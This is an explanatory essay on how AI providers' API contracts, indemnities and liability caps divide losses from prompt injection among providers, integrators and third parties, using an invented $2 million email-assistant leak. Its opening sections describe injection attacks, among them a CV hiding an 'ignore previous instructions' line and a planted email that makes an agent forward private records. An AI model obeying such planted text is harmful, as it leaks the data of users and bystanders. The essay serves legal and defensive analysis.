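# How model API contracts and indemnities divide security risk between AI providers and the companies that build on them

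## Prompt injection and the parties to a model API contract

A model API contract lets one company send text to another company's AI model and use the output. The API, or application programming interface, is the connection between the buyer's software and the model, which runs on the seller's machines. The sellers, called providers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The buyers, called integrators, build their own products on a provider's model, and the contracts usually call them the "Customer". Like most commercial agreements, a model API contract divides the cost of things going wrong between its two signatories.

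Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text intended to make a model that reads it follow the attacker's instructions. Security agencies doubt that anyone will ever eliminate it. Some losses will therefore occur even when both the AI provider and the company building on its model take care, and the contract between them largely determines who pays for those losses.

### How planted text becomes a command

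A language model receives the integrator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request and any email, file or web page that the product fetches as a single run of text. It then predicts a likely continuation one small piece, or token, at a time. Nothing in that process reliably separates instructions to follow from material to work on.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. The tool sends a model instructions to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, followed by the CV itself. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow that line as an instruction.

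Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page, email or tool result. Indirect injection raises the harder contractual problem because the attacker can be a stranger to everyone involved and needs only to get text to the model, without an account or password.

How much harm a prompt injection causes depends on what the product can do. A chatbot that follows planted text gives a bad answer, but an agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, may take a bad action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions direct a user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack works only if the agent can read untrusted text, reach private data and send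 messages out, a combination practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these capabilities stops the attack, but it also removes a good part of what people want an email agent for.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem before. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and many early websites built their queries by inserting visitors' input directly into prewritten SQL. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a surname field could change the query and so read or alter the whole database.

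Using parameterised queries throughout a program prevents SQL injection for every possible input. The programmer gives the database engine a command with a blank for a value, such as a surname, and supplies the value separately. The engine treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks exactly like a command.

David C argues that developers cannot build a strict separation between instructions and data into a language model, because inside the model there is only ever the "next token". They can train the model to rank its instructions above anything in a document that resembles one, mark the document off with tags, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures help, but the model itself still lacks the distinction, and a filter for known phrases fails as soon as an attacker rewords the attack. David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", the security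 term for a trusted component that a less trusted party tricks into using its powers on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging. A language model may be unsuitable for uses where a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The history of SQL injection is also relevant to incentives. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and better defaults became normal only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. Many websites thus stayed vulnerable for years to a flaw that had a complete technical fix, which is some reason to ask who pays for a flaw as well as what engineers can do about it.

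Later official statements have not softened the NCSC's position. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand treat prompt injection as a weakness that every agent inherits from its underlying model. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out quite a few products already on sale, including email assistants. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the danger to the combination of autonomy, tool access and operational privileges. The iTnews headline *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* states the agency's view more bluntly.

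Sellers of models give similar advice. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the security training organisation SANS consider instructions in a prompt to be only suggestions to the model. They recommend a default-deny control, in which the surrounding software refuses any action that a rule does not expressly permit.

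The claim that prompt injection "cannot be fixed" applies to the model, and a product can have defenses outside its model. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, converts the user's request into code in a restricted programming language. A special interpreter then tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules as the code runs, so text from a stranger's email cannot quietly take over the commands. The model is still just as easy to confuse, but security depends less on it. The Forum credits the design with deterministic guarantees, which do not depend on a detector guessing correctly, but cautions that hard limits alone may sacrifice too much usefulness.

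Fixing prompt injection involves two jobs, making the model less likely to follow injected instructions and limiting what it can do if it follows them. Different companies are in a position to do each job.

### Who controls what

Up to six parties, not counting the attacker, can be involved between the training of a model and the harm a prompt injection causes. The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer, but often nobody can identify the attacker or collect money from them, so the other parties bear the loss.

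| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains the model and sells access to it | Training, including how firmly the model ranks the integrator's instructions above outside text; attack detectors that run with the model |
| Cloud reseller | Sells a provider's model through its own cloud service, as Amazon does with Anthropic's | Hosting, account security, any filters it adds, and the terms on which it sells |
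| Integrator | Builds a product on the model | The system prompt, the tools and data within the product's reach, its permissions, its logs, and the points at which a person must approve an action |
| Tool or connector supplier | Links the product to mail, files, calendars or other services | The tool's code and much of what the tool returns to the model |
| End customer | Uses the product | Which accounts to connect, which permissions to grant, and whether to approve an action when asked |
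| Affected outsider | Has data or money that the product handles | Usually nothing |

An integrator that buys through a cloud reseller normally contracts with the reseller, which then takes the provider's role in the contract even though another company trained the model. If a tool supplier's tool is compromised, it may run hostile code. It may also carry a prompt injection, since whatever the tool returns goes straight into the text the model is working on.

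The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" along this chain. Its founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have an interest in not carrying that responsibility alone, but the description is hard to dispute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same situation from the regulator's side. Microsoft partly funded the work, though its proposals would extend regulation to the companies developing the models. The paper observes that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job are often smaller and less technically able, and they work closest to where the harm occurs. Knowledge fails to pass along the chain, sometimes because a company keeps it confidential and sometimes because the risk arises only when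 two companies' technologies are combined.

The risk of prompt injection can be hard for either party to assess alone. A provider can measure how often its model follows instructions planted in the text it processes, but may not know that an integrator has connected the model to a database of personal records. The integrator knows about the database but largely has to trust that the model will resist planted instructions.

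The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the companies that build systems on them and the organisations that use those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the model's maker can deal with some risks more reliably than every downstream company could by building its own safeguard, while other risks appear only once somebody has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. Its examples of the first kind are models that reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content. Prompt injection is a risk of both kinds, since the model is susceptible to it and the damage depends on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to American experience with ordinary software, where some vendors made users manage risks they lacked practical control over, and security suffered.

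Human approval, which looks like the cheapest control in the table, is less reliable than it seems. The integrator decides when the product must ask for approval, but the end customer has to read and consider each request. People who see many requests may approve them without thinking, and the Forum concedes that such approval steps can create an illusion of oversight.

It is also difficult to work out who failed after an attack. In one scenario from the May 2026 guide, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. In the logs, this looks like normal activity by a trusted agent. An integrator that wanted to blame its provider or a tool supplier would have to build its case from records like these.

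### An invented loss and the clauses that divide it

The following case and its figures are invented to show how the clauses work. An integrator sells an email assistant to businesses and pays its provider $120,000 a year in API fees. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks up information in the end customers' files and sends replies. An attacker sends it an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends out the records of 20,000 people. The integrator spends $400,000 on its response, including investigators, lawyers and letters to the people affected, and faces $1.6 million in claims. The total is $2 million, or nearly seventeen years of API fees. Nobody has broken into the provider's servers, and the API has worked normally throughout.

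The provider's standard terms, published online, apply unless the integrator negotiated better ones. What the integrator can recover under the standard terms depends on a few legal mechanisms.

A third-party claim is a claim by someone who did not sign the contract. The end customers have a contract with the integrator but not with the provider, and the 20,000 people may have no contract with either. Under the agreement between provider and integrator, the $1.6 million is therefore all third-party claims, while the $400,000 is the integrator's own loss.

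An indemnity is a promise to defend the other party against specified claims by third parties and to pay what those third parties are awarded. A promise that covers only copyright claims does not cover a claim over leaked records, and an indemnity against third-party claims would not normally cover the $400,000 in any case. An indemnity can also require the integrator to protect the provider.

The integrator would first try to recover its own loss under a warranty, a contractual promise that something is true or that the service will meet a stated standard. If the provider had warranted that its model would resist planted instructions, the leak would be evidence of a breach. If the provider had promised only that the service would match its documentation, the integrator would have to find a false statement in the documentation.

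Proving a breach does not make every resulting loss recoverable. Contracts usually exclude indirect damages, which are losses the breach causes through some further event, such as the profits the integrator loses when end customers leave. The line between direct and indirect damages is not always clear, and lawyers could argue over which category the cost of 20,000 letters belongs to.

The last term is the liability cap, the most that one party can owe the other under the contract. Providers often set it at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Here that would be $120,000, or 6% of the $2 million. To recover anything, the integrator must show either that the provider broke a promise or that an indemnity applies, and also that the contract does not exclude the loss. Even if it recovered the full $120,000, it would still have to cover $1.88 million from insurance, another party in the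 chain, or its own funds.

The evidence could support any of three answers to whether dividing liability this way leads anyone to fix the flaw. Perhaps nobody has enough reason to fix it. The provider can retrain the model but stands to lose at most a year's fees under such a cap, the integrator bears nearly all of the loss but cannot retrain the model, and the 20,000 people had no say in what either company did. A more favourable reading is that the incentive falls on the integrator, as it should. The integrator chose to let one assistant read strangers' mail, open private files and send messages, and could perhaps have withheld one of those powers for far less than a more resistant model would cost to develop. Or the providers' reasons may come from outside the contract, whether from customers who will not buy a model they dare not connect to their email, from regulation, or from the embarrassment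 of a published attack. In that case, the liability clauses would be a poor guide to who fixes the flaw.

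## What standard terms say when an injection attack causes a loss

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, the integrator with the email assistant would probably recover nothing from its provider. Neither company promises that its models will resist planted instructions, and each makes the integrator responsible for what its product sends to the model. If the integrator could prove that the provider broke some other promise, the liability cap would usually limit its recovery to $120,000 of the $2 million loss. The integrator has a few arguments for recovering more, most of them under OpenAI's contract, but only one could lift the cap.

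### The documents and their dates

OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to online contracts. OpenAI published the previous version in May 2025, and it took effect on 31 May, according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). The May 2025 text remains a good guide to the liability clauses. A government edition, which the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026, has the same warranty, security promise and exclusion of indirect damages. It also has the same cap, with added exceptions for matters such as fraud and personal injury. The public agreement's exclusion of indirect damages, as captured by ConductAtlas in August 2026, also matches the May 2025 text.

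The contract also includes several other documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, override the main agreement wherever the two conflict, so an integrator that reads only the main agreement may miss a change.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, and Anthropic can change them by posting a new version 30 days before it takes effect. ConductAtlas dates Google's current cloud terms, which cover its models and its other cloud services, to 12 October 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also sell models under general cloud agreements, which have long had the same basic terms: they exclude indirect damages and cap liability at about a year's fees.

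### Whose text the planted email is

The attack on the email assistant begins with a message from a stranger. If the contract treats that message as the integrator's Input, the integrator is responsible for it and may have to pay if someone sues the provider over what followed.

Anthropic defines Inputs as "submissions to the Services by Customer or its Users". The attacker wrote the email, but the integrator's software fetched it and sent it to the API, so the natural reading is that the integrator submitted it. OpenAI's looser definition, roughly whatever the customer and its end users input to the services, leads to the same result because, like Anthropic's, it doesn't depend on who wrote the content.

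There is a good reason for Input to include text the customer did not write. The customer keeps its rights in Input, and both providers restrict their own use of it. An integrator that sends a client's lease to a model for summarising did not write the lease, but would want those protections to cover it. A definition that excluded text written by others would remove them from much of what integrators process.

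The addendum to OpenAI's agreement that covers its accredited government service supports the broad reading. It refers to end users who "generate content that is provided as Input", which treats writing a text as separate from submitting it. The addendum requires those end users to be the customer's own people or to log in. That rule would not have helped with the email assistant, because the attacker never used the product and only wrote to someone who did.

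The integrator can still argue for a narrower meaning. The sentence in OpenAI's terms that makes the customer "responsible for all Input" also has the customer warrant that it has the rights, licences and permissions to provide that input. The integrator could therefore argue that the sentence covers legal rights in the material, such as copyright and privacy, and does not make the customer guarantee that no email contains a planted instruction. An arbitrator might have some sympathy, particularly since nobody can screen out every such instruction. But the sentence joins the two obligations with "and", and the first is not limited to legal rights.

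Courts often interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, which would help the integrator. Anthropic tries to prevent this with a clause that treats neither party as the drafter. Both providers also send most disputes to private arbitration, so an arbitrator could decide what "Input" means without other integrators learning the answer.

The definitions fit less well when the provider's own software fetches the hostile text. If the integrator's product sends a question and a search tool on the provider's servers retrieves a poisoned web page, the integrator has submitted the question but hardly the page. Under OpenAI's contract this may make little difference, because OpenAI disclaims responsibility for both third-party content and Customer Content (its term for Input and Output together), including any "security failures" they cause. Anthropic disclaims responsibility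 for features and content that third parties make available through its services, but it is less clear that this covers a page found by Anthropic's own search tool.

The contracts also cover the model's reply, which they call Output. In the invented case, the Output was a command to send out the records. OpenAI makes the integrator "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Anthropic requires the integrator to evaluate whether Outputs suit its purpose before using them, and to consider where a person should review them. An assistant that automatically sends emails acts on Output that nobody has evaluated. The contracts therefore make the integrator responsible for both the message that started the attack and the command that completed it, even though the failure between them happened inside the provider's model.

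### Warranties

OpenAI's only warranty about how its services perform is that they will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" when the customer uses them in accordance with the agreement. Beyond that, it supplies them "as is" and does not promise to correct defects.

The definition covers documentation that OpenAI publishes as well as anything it gives the customer, so the integrator can search both for a statement that the attack proved false. A developer guide stating flatly that the model ignores instructions in emails would support a good claim, but one stating that OpenAI trains the model to resist them would not, since a model with that training can still fail. A test score would not help much either, because a single successful attack would be consistent with a report that the model resisted 99% of test attacks.

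A provider can thus promise almost nothing about injection under this warranty by describing its training and test results and warning that attacks sometimes succeed. An honest provider would probably write much the same documentation. The warranty has some value because it gives the provider a reason not to exaggerate, but it gives no reason to make the model more resistant than the documentation describes.

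OpenAI was blunter in its earlier *Business Terms*, where it expressly declined to promise that use of its services would be "secure". By May 2025 OpenAI had removed the word. An integrator would have only a weak argument that the deletion was meaningful, because OpenAI still disclaims every warranty it does not expressly give, and the May 2025 text added the disclaimer about security failures arising from Customer Content and third-party content.

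Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It does not warrant that its services match their documentation. It supplies the services and their outputs "as is" and "as available", and specifically disclaims any warranty that either will be accurate or error-free. An integrator on these terms therefore cannot claim that the leak breached a performance warranty.

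Google disclaims warranties in much the same way. Its terms for US government customers make an exception for promises made expressly elsewhere in the contract, such as service-level agreements. Those agreements typically cover matters like uptime, and a service can stay available while following an attacker's instructions.

Google Cloud warrants for one year that its "Premium Software", a class of paid programs that customers run on systems under their own control, will perform in material conformance with its documentation. If it does not, Google will repair or replace it, or else refund prepaid fees and release the customer from future payments. The customer has no other remedy under that warranty. The warranty does not cover a model reached through Google's hosted API, which is a service, but it shows that even a warranty of performance may not compensate the customer for damage caused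 by a faulty product.

### Security commitments

OpenAI makes a firmer promise about security. In section 5.1 of its agreement, it promises to follow its "Security Measures", a separate three-page document whose version number, 111124, suggests November 2024. These include multi-factor authentication for staff, encryption of stored data, separation of one customer's data from another's, background checks, yearly penetration tests, and guards and cameras at its buildings. Every specific measure concerns infrastructure, staff or suppliers, not how a model responds to hostile text. In the invented case, nobody stole an OpenAI password or entered an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could have followed every measure and the assistant could still have leaked 20,000 records.

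The integrator's best reply relies on the general language around the list. OpenAI promises to maintain "industry best practices" for preventing, among other things, the unauthorised input and disclosure of data. A planted email closely resembles unauthorised input, and the leak was clearly an unauthorised disclosure. OpenAI also promises to run a vulnerability management programme "designed to ensure the prompt remediation of vulnerabilities" affecting its services. Researchers and security agencies have documented prompt injection for years, so the integrator could argue that it is a vulnerability OpenAI has failed to remediate.

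I would expect most arbitrators to reject both points.

The examples under the first promise concern employees' access rights and OpenAI's own use of customer data, so the promise seems to cover people and systems inside OpenAI. The second is a promise to run a programme, and a programme can meet that description even if some vulnerabilities remain. It is also hard to blame OpenAI for not fully removing prompt injection from its models when the security agencies think nobody can.

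The phrase "industry best practices" could come to require more of OpenAI over time, even if the contract's wording stays the same. If most large providers ran an injection detector by default and OpenAI did not, an integrator could argue that OpenAI had fallen below the standard.

OpenAI can also revise the measures. If a revision materially weakens them as a whole, the customer may leave by giving notice within five business days of the update. Government customers negotiated a slightly better rule, under which the five days start when they become aware of the update.

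The data processing addendum, which governs how a provider handles personal data on a customer's behalf, adds little. In the version effective from 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises reasonable and appropriate measures to protect personal data "as set forth in the Agreement", which refers back to the same list. The addendum also makes the customer responsible for certain configuration and design decisions. Its examples are retention and deletion, but OpenAI could argue that letting an assistant read files and send mail is also such a decision.

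The leak might count as a personal data breach under the addendum, which defines the term to include a breach of security that leads to the unauthorised disclosure of data OpenAI processes. The leaked records did pass through OpenAI's model. If the leak qualifies, OpenAI must notify the customer and give reasonable assistance, but the addendum does not add a duty to pay the customer's costs.

OpenAI also agrees to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. The integrator could argue that a model that followed an attacker's instructions broke this promise, but the argument is probably wrong. The addendum defines the customer's instructions as the contract documents and whatever the customer specifies through the service's tools. OpenAI did what those documents describe when it accepted the integrator's API request and returned a response. Under the contract, that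 request was the customer's instruction, regardless of what the email inside it contained.

### The confidentiality argument

The integrator has a better argument under the confidentiality terms, and can make it against both providers. OpenAI and Anthropic each treat Input and Output as the customer's confidential information, so the provider had to protect the 20,000 records once the assistant had looked them up and sent them to the model. OpenAI must take "reasonable measures" and Anthropic must use at least "reasonable care", and neither duty depends on a list of infrastructure controls.

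The provider would first argue that it disclosed nothing to the attacker. It returned the model's response to the integrator, which already had the records, and the integrator's own software then emailed them out. That argument seems strong on the facts of the invented case.

The provider's defense to a confidentiality claim would be weaker if its own software had sent the data. Suppose hidden instructions told the model to use a browsing tool on the provider's servers to open a web address with confidential records encoded in it. The provider's own machine would then have delivered those records to the attacker. An integrator whose product relies on tools hosted by the provider may therefore have a better confidentiality claim than one that runs every tool itself.

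Either way, the integrator would still have to show that the provider's precautions were unreasonable. A successful attack does not prove that, because reasonable care does not mean perfect protection. The integrator would need evidence that the provider knew of an effective and affordable defence and failed to use it, and the provider would hold most of that evidence. The provider would respond by citing the permissions that the integrator gave its assistant.

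### Indirect damages, the cap and gross negligence

An integrator that proves a breach still faces the contract's limits on damages. OpenAI's terms exclude indirect damages, including lost profits, unless OpenAI breaches its Security Measures or either party breaches confidentiality. An integrator that proved one of those breaches could claim for the customers it lost as well as for the cost of investigators and notification letters.

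A separate clause caps each party's total liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event. Its list of exceptions is shorter: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's duty to pay its bills. The list leaves out breaches of the Security Measures and of confidentiality, so the integrator may claim more kinds of loss after a security breach but still cannot collect more than $120,000.

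The wider claim still has some value. Suppose an arbitrator accepted only $50,000 of the $400,000 response costs as direct. The integrator would recover $50,000 if OpenAI had breached only its documentation warranty, but could recover the full $120,000 if OpenAI had breached its Security Measures, because it would not matter whether the costs were direct.

OpenAI also lifts the exclusion when the customer breaches the agreement's restrictions on use, one of which forbids using the services in a way that violates third parties' rights. After a leak, OpenAI could argue that the assistant violated the privacy rights of 20,000 people, and claim its own indirect losses from the integrator. The integrator would answer that the attacker committed the violation. The dispute also affects the indemnity, so it could cost the integrator more than it first appears.

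Anthropic's clause is simpler and stricter. It excludes indirect damages and lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and caps liability at the previous twelve months' fees. Only indemnities are exempt from these limits, so a breach of confidentiality does not remove them. Both limits apply to claims in contract, negligence and product liability. If an arbitrator accepted $50,000 of the response costs as direct, the integrator would recover that amount from Anthropic however it had proved the breach.

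Google's cap also equals the fees for the previous twelve months, and is $5,000 for free services. Google revised the clause on the amount of liability in October 2025 to include its Workspace office software, according to Google Cloud's log of changes to its terms.

A cap based on past fees is low for new products. If the attack had come two months after the integrator began paying $10,000 a month, the cap would have been $20,000, or 1% of the loss. OpenAI's agreement lets customers that buy through a reseller pay the reseller, but the cap counts only what the customer "paid to OpenAI", which on a literal reading could be nothing. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, but an integrator could avoid the dispute by settling the point in its order form, which takes precedence over the standard agreement.

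The integrator may also lose access to the model after an attack. OpenAI can suspend a customer to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", which includes use that could reasonably result in a security risk. Anthropic can suspend access when it reasonably believes its services are at risk or under attack, and accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. A suspension could cost the integrator more than the original leak if its product depends on one provider.

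An integrator claiming for its own losses can recover more than OpenAI's liability cap only if it shows gross negligence. California law governs OpenAI's contracts with most customers outside Europe, and California courts generally require a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonably careful person would do. A provider that trains its models to resist injection, tests them and warns customers about the remaining risk has taken some care. An extreme departure is also hard to show because competitors' models share the weakness.

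The integrator would have a stronger case for gross negligence if, for instance, the provider had switched off a working detector to save money or concealed an attack that it knew criminals were using against its customers. Even then, gross negligence only removes the limits on liability. The integrator would still need a claim, for breach of contract or on some other legal basis, to which those limits would otherwise have applied.

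OpenAI might also use the exception against an integrator that ignored the six agencies' advice on limiting agents' access and connected its assistant to every file its customers held. It could accuse the integrator of gross negligence and claim damages without a cap. Anthropic's terms contain no exception for gross negligence by either side, so whether a company can limit its liability for gross negligence under those terms depends on the law.

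### When an outsider sues the provider

OpenAI's agreement expressly gives no rights to outsiders, such as the 20,000 people whose records leaked, but its liability cap does not bind them either. If they had a legal basis for suing the provider directly, they could seek their full losses, and the customer's indemnity would then determine who pays.

OpenAI requires the customer to defend it, and to cover what it must pay, in any third-party proceeding "related to" Customer Applications, Customer Content, or use of the services in violation of the agreement. A Customer Application is any product that integrates with OpenAI's API, so the email assistant is one. Almost any lawsuit over an injection attack on an integrator's product would relate to that product, which is enough to trigger the obligation even if the integrator was not careless and the planted email does not count as Input.

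The cap does not apply to the customer's indemnity, which also has no exception for claims that arise partly from OpenAI's own fault. If OpenAI had failed to maintain its Security Measures and that had contributed to the leak, the integrator would apparently still owe the indemnity and would have to bring a separate, capped claim for the breach.

OpenAI has widened this indemnity over time. The indemnity in its *Business Terms* covered Customer Applications and Input, and the May 2025 agreement adds Output. The *Business Terms* also exempted indemnities from the exclusion of indirect damages, but the May 2025 agreement does not. An integrator could therefore argue that an award to a third party is an indirect loss to OpenAI, and that the exclusion bars OpenAI from recovering it. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading, because the indemnity is meant to cover such awards and would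 otherwise cover very little.

The indemnity Anthropic requires from customers is narrower. It covers claims related to Inputs or other data the customer provides, and claims related to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy, service-specific terms or restrictions on use, but it does not cover the customer's application as such. Anthropic is not indemnified to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

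The first difference may matter less than it seems for the email assistant. The attacker's email is probably an Input. Even if it is not, the leaked records became Inputs when the assistant sent them to the model, and a lawsuit over their disclosure is related to them. Anthropic's narrower wording would matter more if Anthropic's own search tool fetched a poisoned page and the model then took a harmful action that did not involve the customer's data. OpenAI's indemnity would cover a lawsuit over that action because it involved a Customer Application, while Anthropic's might not.

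Google's customer indemnity is closer to OpenAI's in scope. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the customer must defend Google against third-party claims arising from the customer's data, applications and projects, or from breaches of the acceptable-use policy, and the October 2026 revision extended the clause to breaches involving AI agents. But the customer owes the indemnity only "to the extent" that the claim arises from these causes. This wording gives an integrator more room than OpenAI's "related to" does to argue that part of the loss came from the model.

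OpenAI's terms for US government customers omit the customer's indemnity because such clauses conflict with procurement law. Instead, the customer warrants that its applications and content will not give rise to third-party claims against OpenAI. A government department that breaches this warranty owes ordinary damages, which are subject to the liability cap. OpenAI can evidently do business without an uncapped indemnity when the law requires it to, though the government's size as a customer may have made the concession easier.

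### The invented loss under both contracts

The following amounts are the most that the integrator could recover from its provider towards its $2 million loss, before legal costs.

| What the integrator proves | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No breach by the provider | $0 | $0 |
| Breach of the documentation warranty | $120,000, direct losses only | No such warranty |
| Breach of the Security Measures | $120,000, direct or indirect losses | No equivalent list in the main terms |
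| Breach of confidentiality | $120,000, direct or indirect losses | $120,000, direct losses only |
| A breach involving gross negligence | $2 million | $120,000, direct losses only, unless the law overrides the limits |

The top row is the most likely outcome, because the attack could succeed without either provider breaking a promise. In the middle rows, the integrator recovers at most 6% of its loss. Arbitrating a disputed breach could easily cost a large part of $120,000, so many integrators would sensibly decide against it.

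The table assumes that the claimants sue the integrator. If they instead sued OpenAI and won the same $1.6 million, and OpenAI spent $200,000 on its defence, the integrator would owe OpenAI $1.8 million under the indemnity, which has no cap. The integrator's own $400,000 in response costs would bring its total to $2.2 million. If it then proved that OpenAI had breached its Security Measures, it could recover $120,000 and would still bear $2.08 million. Its recovery is capped at a year's fees unless it proves gross negligence.

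Under Anthropic's terms, the integrator would probably owe the same $1.8 million if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. But if an arbitrator attributed half of the claim to a breach by Anthropic, the indemnity would fall by half and Anthropic would bear $900,000, seven and a half times the cap. Anthropic could therefore lose far more from a third party's lawsuit than from any claim by its customer.

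OpenAI's broader indemnity does not entirely remove that exposure, because OpenAI can collect only what the integrator is able to pay. A company that spends $120,000 a year on API fees may not have $1.8 million, and a serious leak could bankrupt it. If that happened, OpenAI would have to pay the judgment itself.

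## What copyright indemnities cover, and whether any provider covers security losses

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all promise to defend paying customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The same documents contain no equivalent promise for prompt injection, so the integrator pays for the email assistant's disclosure of 20,000 people's records. If the assistant had instead copied a newspaper article into a reply, the provider would probably have paid for the lawyers and any judgment.

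### How copyright cover became standard

Many companies hesitated to use generative AI in 2023 because they feared lawsuits over its output. Developers had trained the models on huge amounts of copyrighted text, images and code, and authors and artists had begun to sue the developers. A business that published a model's output could not easily tell whether that output closely copied somebody's work.

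In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers of its paid Copilot assistants against copyright claims, provided they used its guardrails. It said it wanted to address customers' concerns about liability. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that because Microsoft charges for the Copilots, "we should make this our problem rather than our customers' problem" if using them creates legal issues, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment*. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November, and Anthropic in terms that took effect in January 2024. Microsoft also extended its promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives developers access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

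Four competitors thus made much the same promise within about four months, which suggests that each expected to lose business without one.

### What the promises cover now

A copyright owner may claim that a provider infringed by training a model on the work, or that a particular output reproduces it. Anthropic covers both claims in a single clause. Google Cloud has a separate clause for each, and only the output clause depends on how the customer handles Google's filters.

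| Provider | Training data | Outputs | Does the liability cap apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered in its earlier *Business Terms* | Covered | No |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered, for paid use | No |
| Google Cloud | Covered | Covered if unmodified and from a listed, paid service | Depends on the main agreement |
| Microsoft | Not mentioned in its AI clause | Covered, if the customer meets five conditions | Depends on the licensing agreement |
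| AWS | Not mentioned in its AI clause | Covered, for listed services | No |

These copyright indemnities are valuable because they have no cap. If an integrator that pays $120,000 a year loses a $1.6 million copyright case, the provider could cover the whole judgment, which is more than thirteen times the integrator's annual fees. The integrator would still bear its own losses, such as the cost of withdrawing the product.

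A cloud company's indemnity may not cover every model the company sells. Google Cloud's indemnity covers a list of services that includes its own Gemini, Imagen and Veo models, but it excludes models offered under separate terms. The AWS list also contains only Amazon's own products. An integrator that uses another company's model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, has to look for copyright cover in that other company's terms.

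### Exclusions that matter for a product with tools

Suppose the email assistant drafts a reply that reproduces several paragraphs of a subscription newsletter. The integrator's software shortens the draft, adds a signature and sends it through a separate mail service.

OpenAI withdraws its indemnity where the output was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products it did not supply. Read literally, this excludes nearly everything built on an API, since an API is meant to combine the model with other software. An arbitrator would probably look for a reading that left the indemnity some use, perhaps by excluding only combinations that contributed to the infringement. Anthropic's terms include that limit, since their exclusions for modification and combination apply only "to the extent" that the claim arises from them. Adding a signature to the output or sending it through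 a mail service would not by itself affect Anthropic's indemnity.

Google Cloud's indemnity covers only "unmodified" output, so it might not cover the shortened draft. The equivalent AWS clause does not exclude edited output or output combined with other technology. It does exclude models that the customer has fine-tuned, but only if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning.

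Tools can also make the copied text part of the Input, as when the assistant fetches the newsletter from a website and the model repeats it. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from Inputs, OpenAI excludes output generated from Input the customer had no right to use, and AWS excludes output generated from inputs that infringe. A product that reads outside material therefore has weaker copyright cover than one that relies on what the model learned in training.

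Copyright indemnities differ in how they treat customers that don't use safety features. OpenAI excludes customers that disabled, ignored or did not use any "relevant" citation, filtering or safety feature. AWS excludes those that "fail to enable available filters and other tools", without limiting this to relevant ones. AWS sells a filter for prompt attacks, so it could argue that a customer that left the filter off had lost its copyright cover, even if nobody attacked the product. That would be a harsh result, and the customer could reply that the clause covers only filters connected with infringement. Anthropic has no separate exclusion for unused safety features.

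An integrator might try to claim a security loss under one of these indemnities. If the attacker's email had made the assistant send out an end customer's secret designs, the customer might sue for misappropriation of a trade secret, which is a form of intellectual property. Anthropic's exclusion for Inputs would probably bar the claim, because the designs reached the model as Input. Google Cloud does not classify an agent's actions, such as sending a file, as output. The AWS wording is more promising, since it covers output that "infringes or misappropriates" intellectual property and excludes inputs only if they themselves infringe or misappropriate it. None of these indemnities would cover the loss of the 20,000 personal records, because privacy is not an intellectual property right.

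### Microsoft's jailbreak condition

Microsoft goes further than the other providers by naming a particular defence against attacks on the model. Its indemnity commitment, in the *For Online Services* part of its product terms, has five conditions. Four resemble the other providers' exclusions. The fifth applies to products whose safety settings the customer can change, and requires the customer to adopt every safeguard on a separate list.

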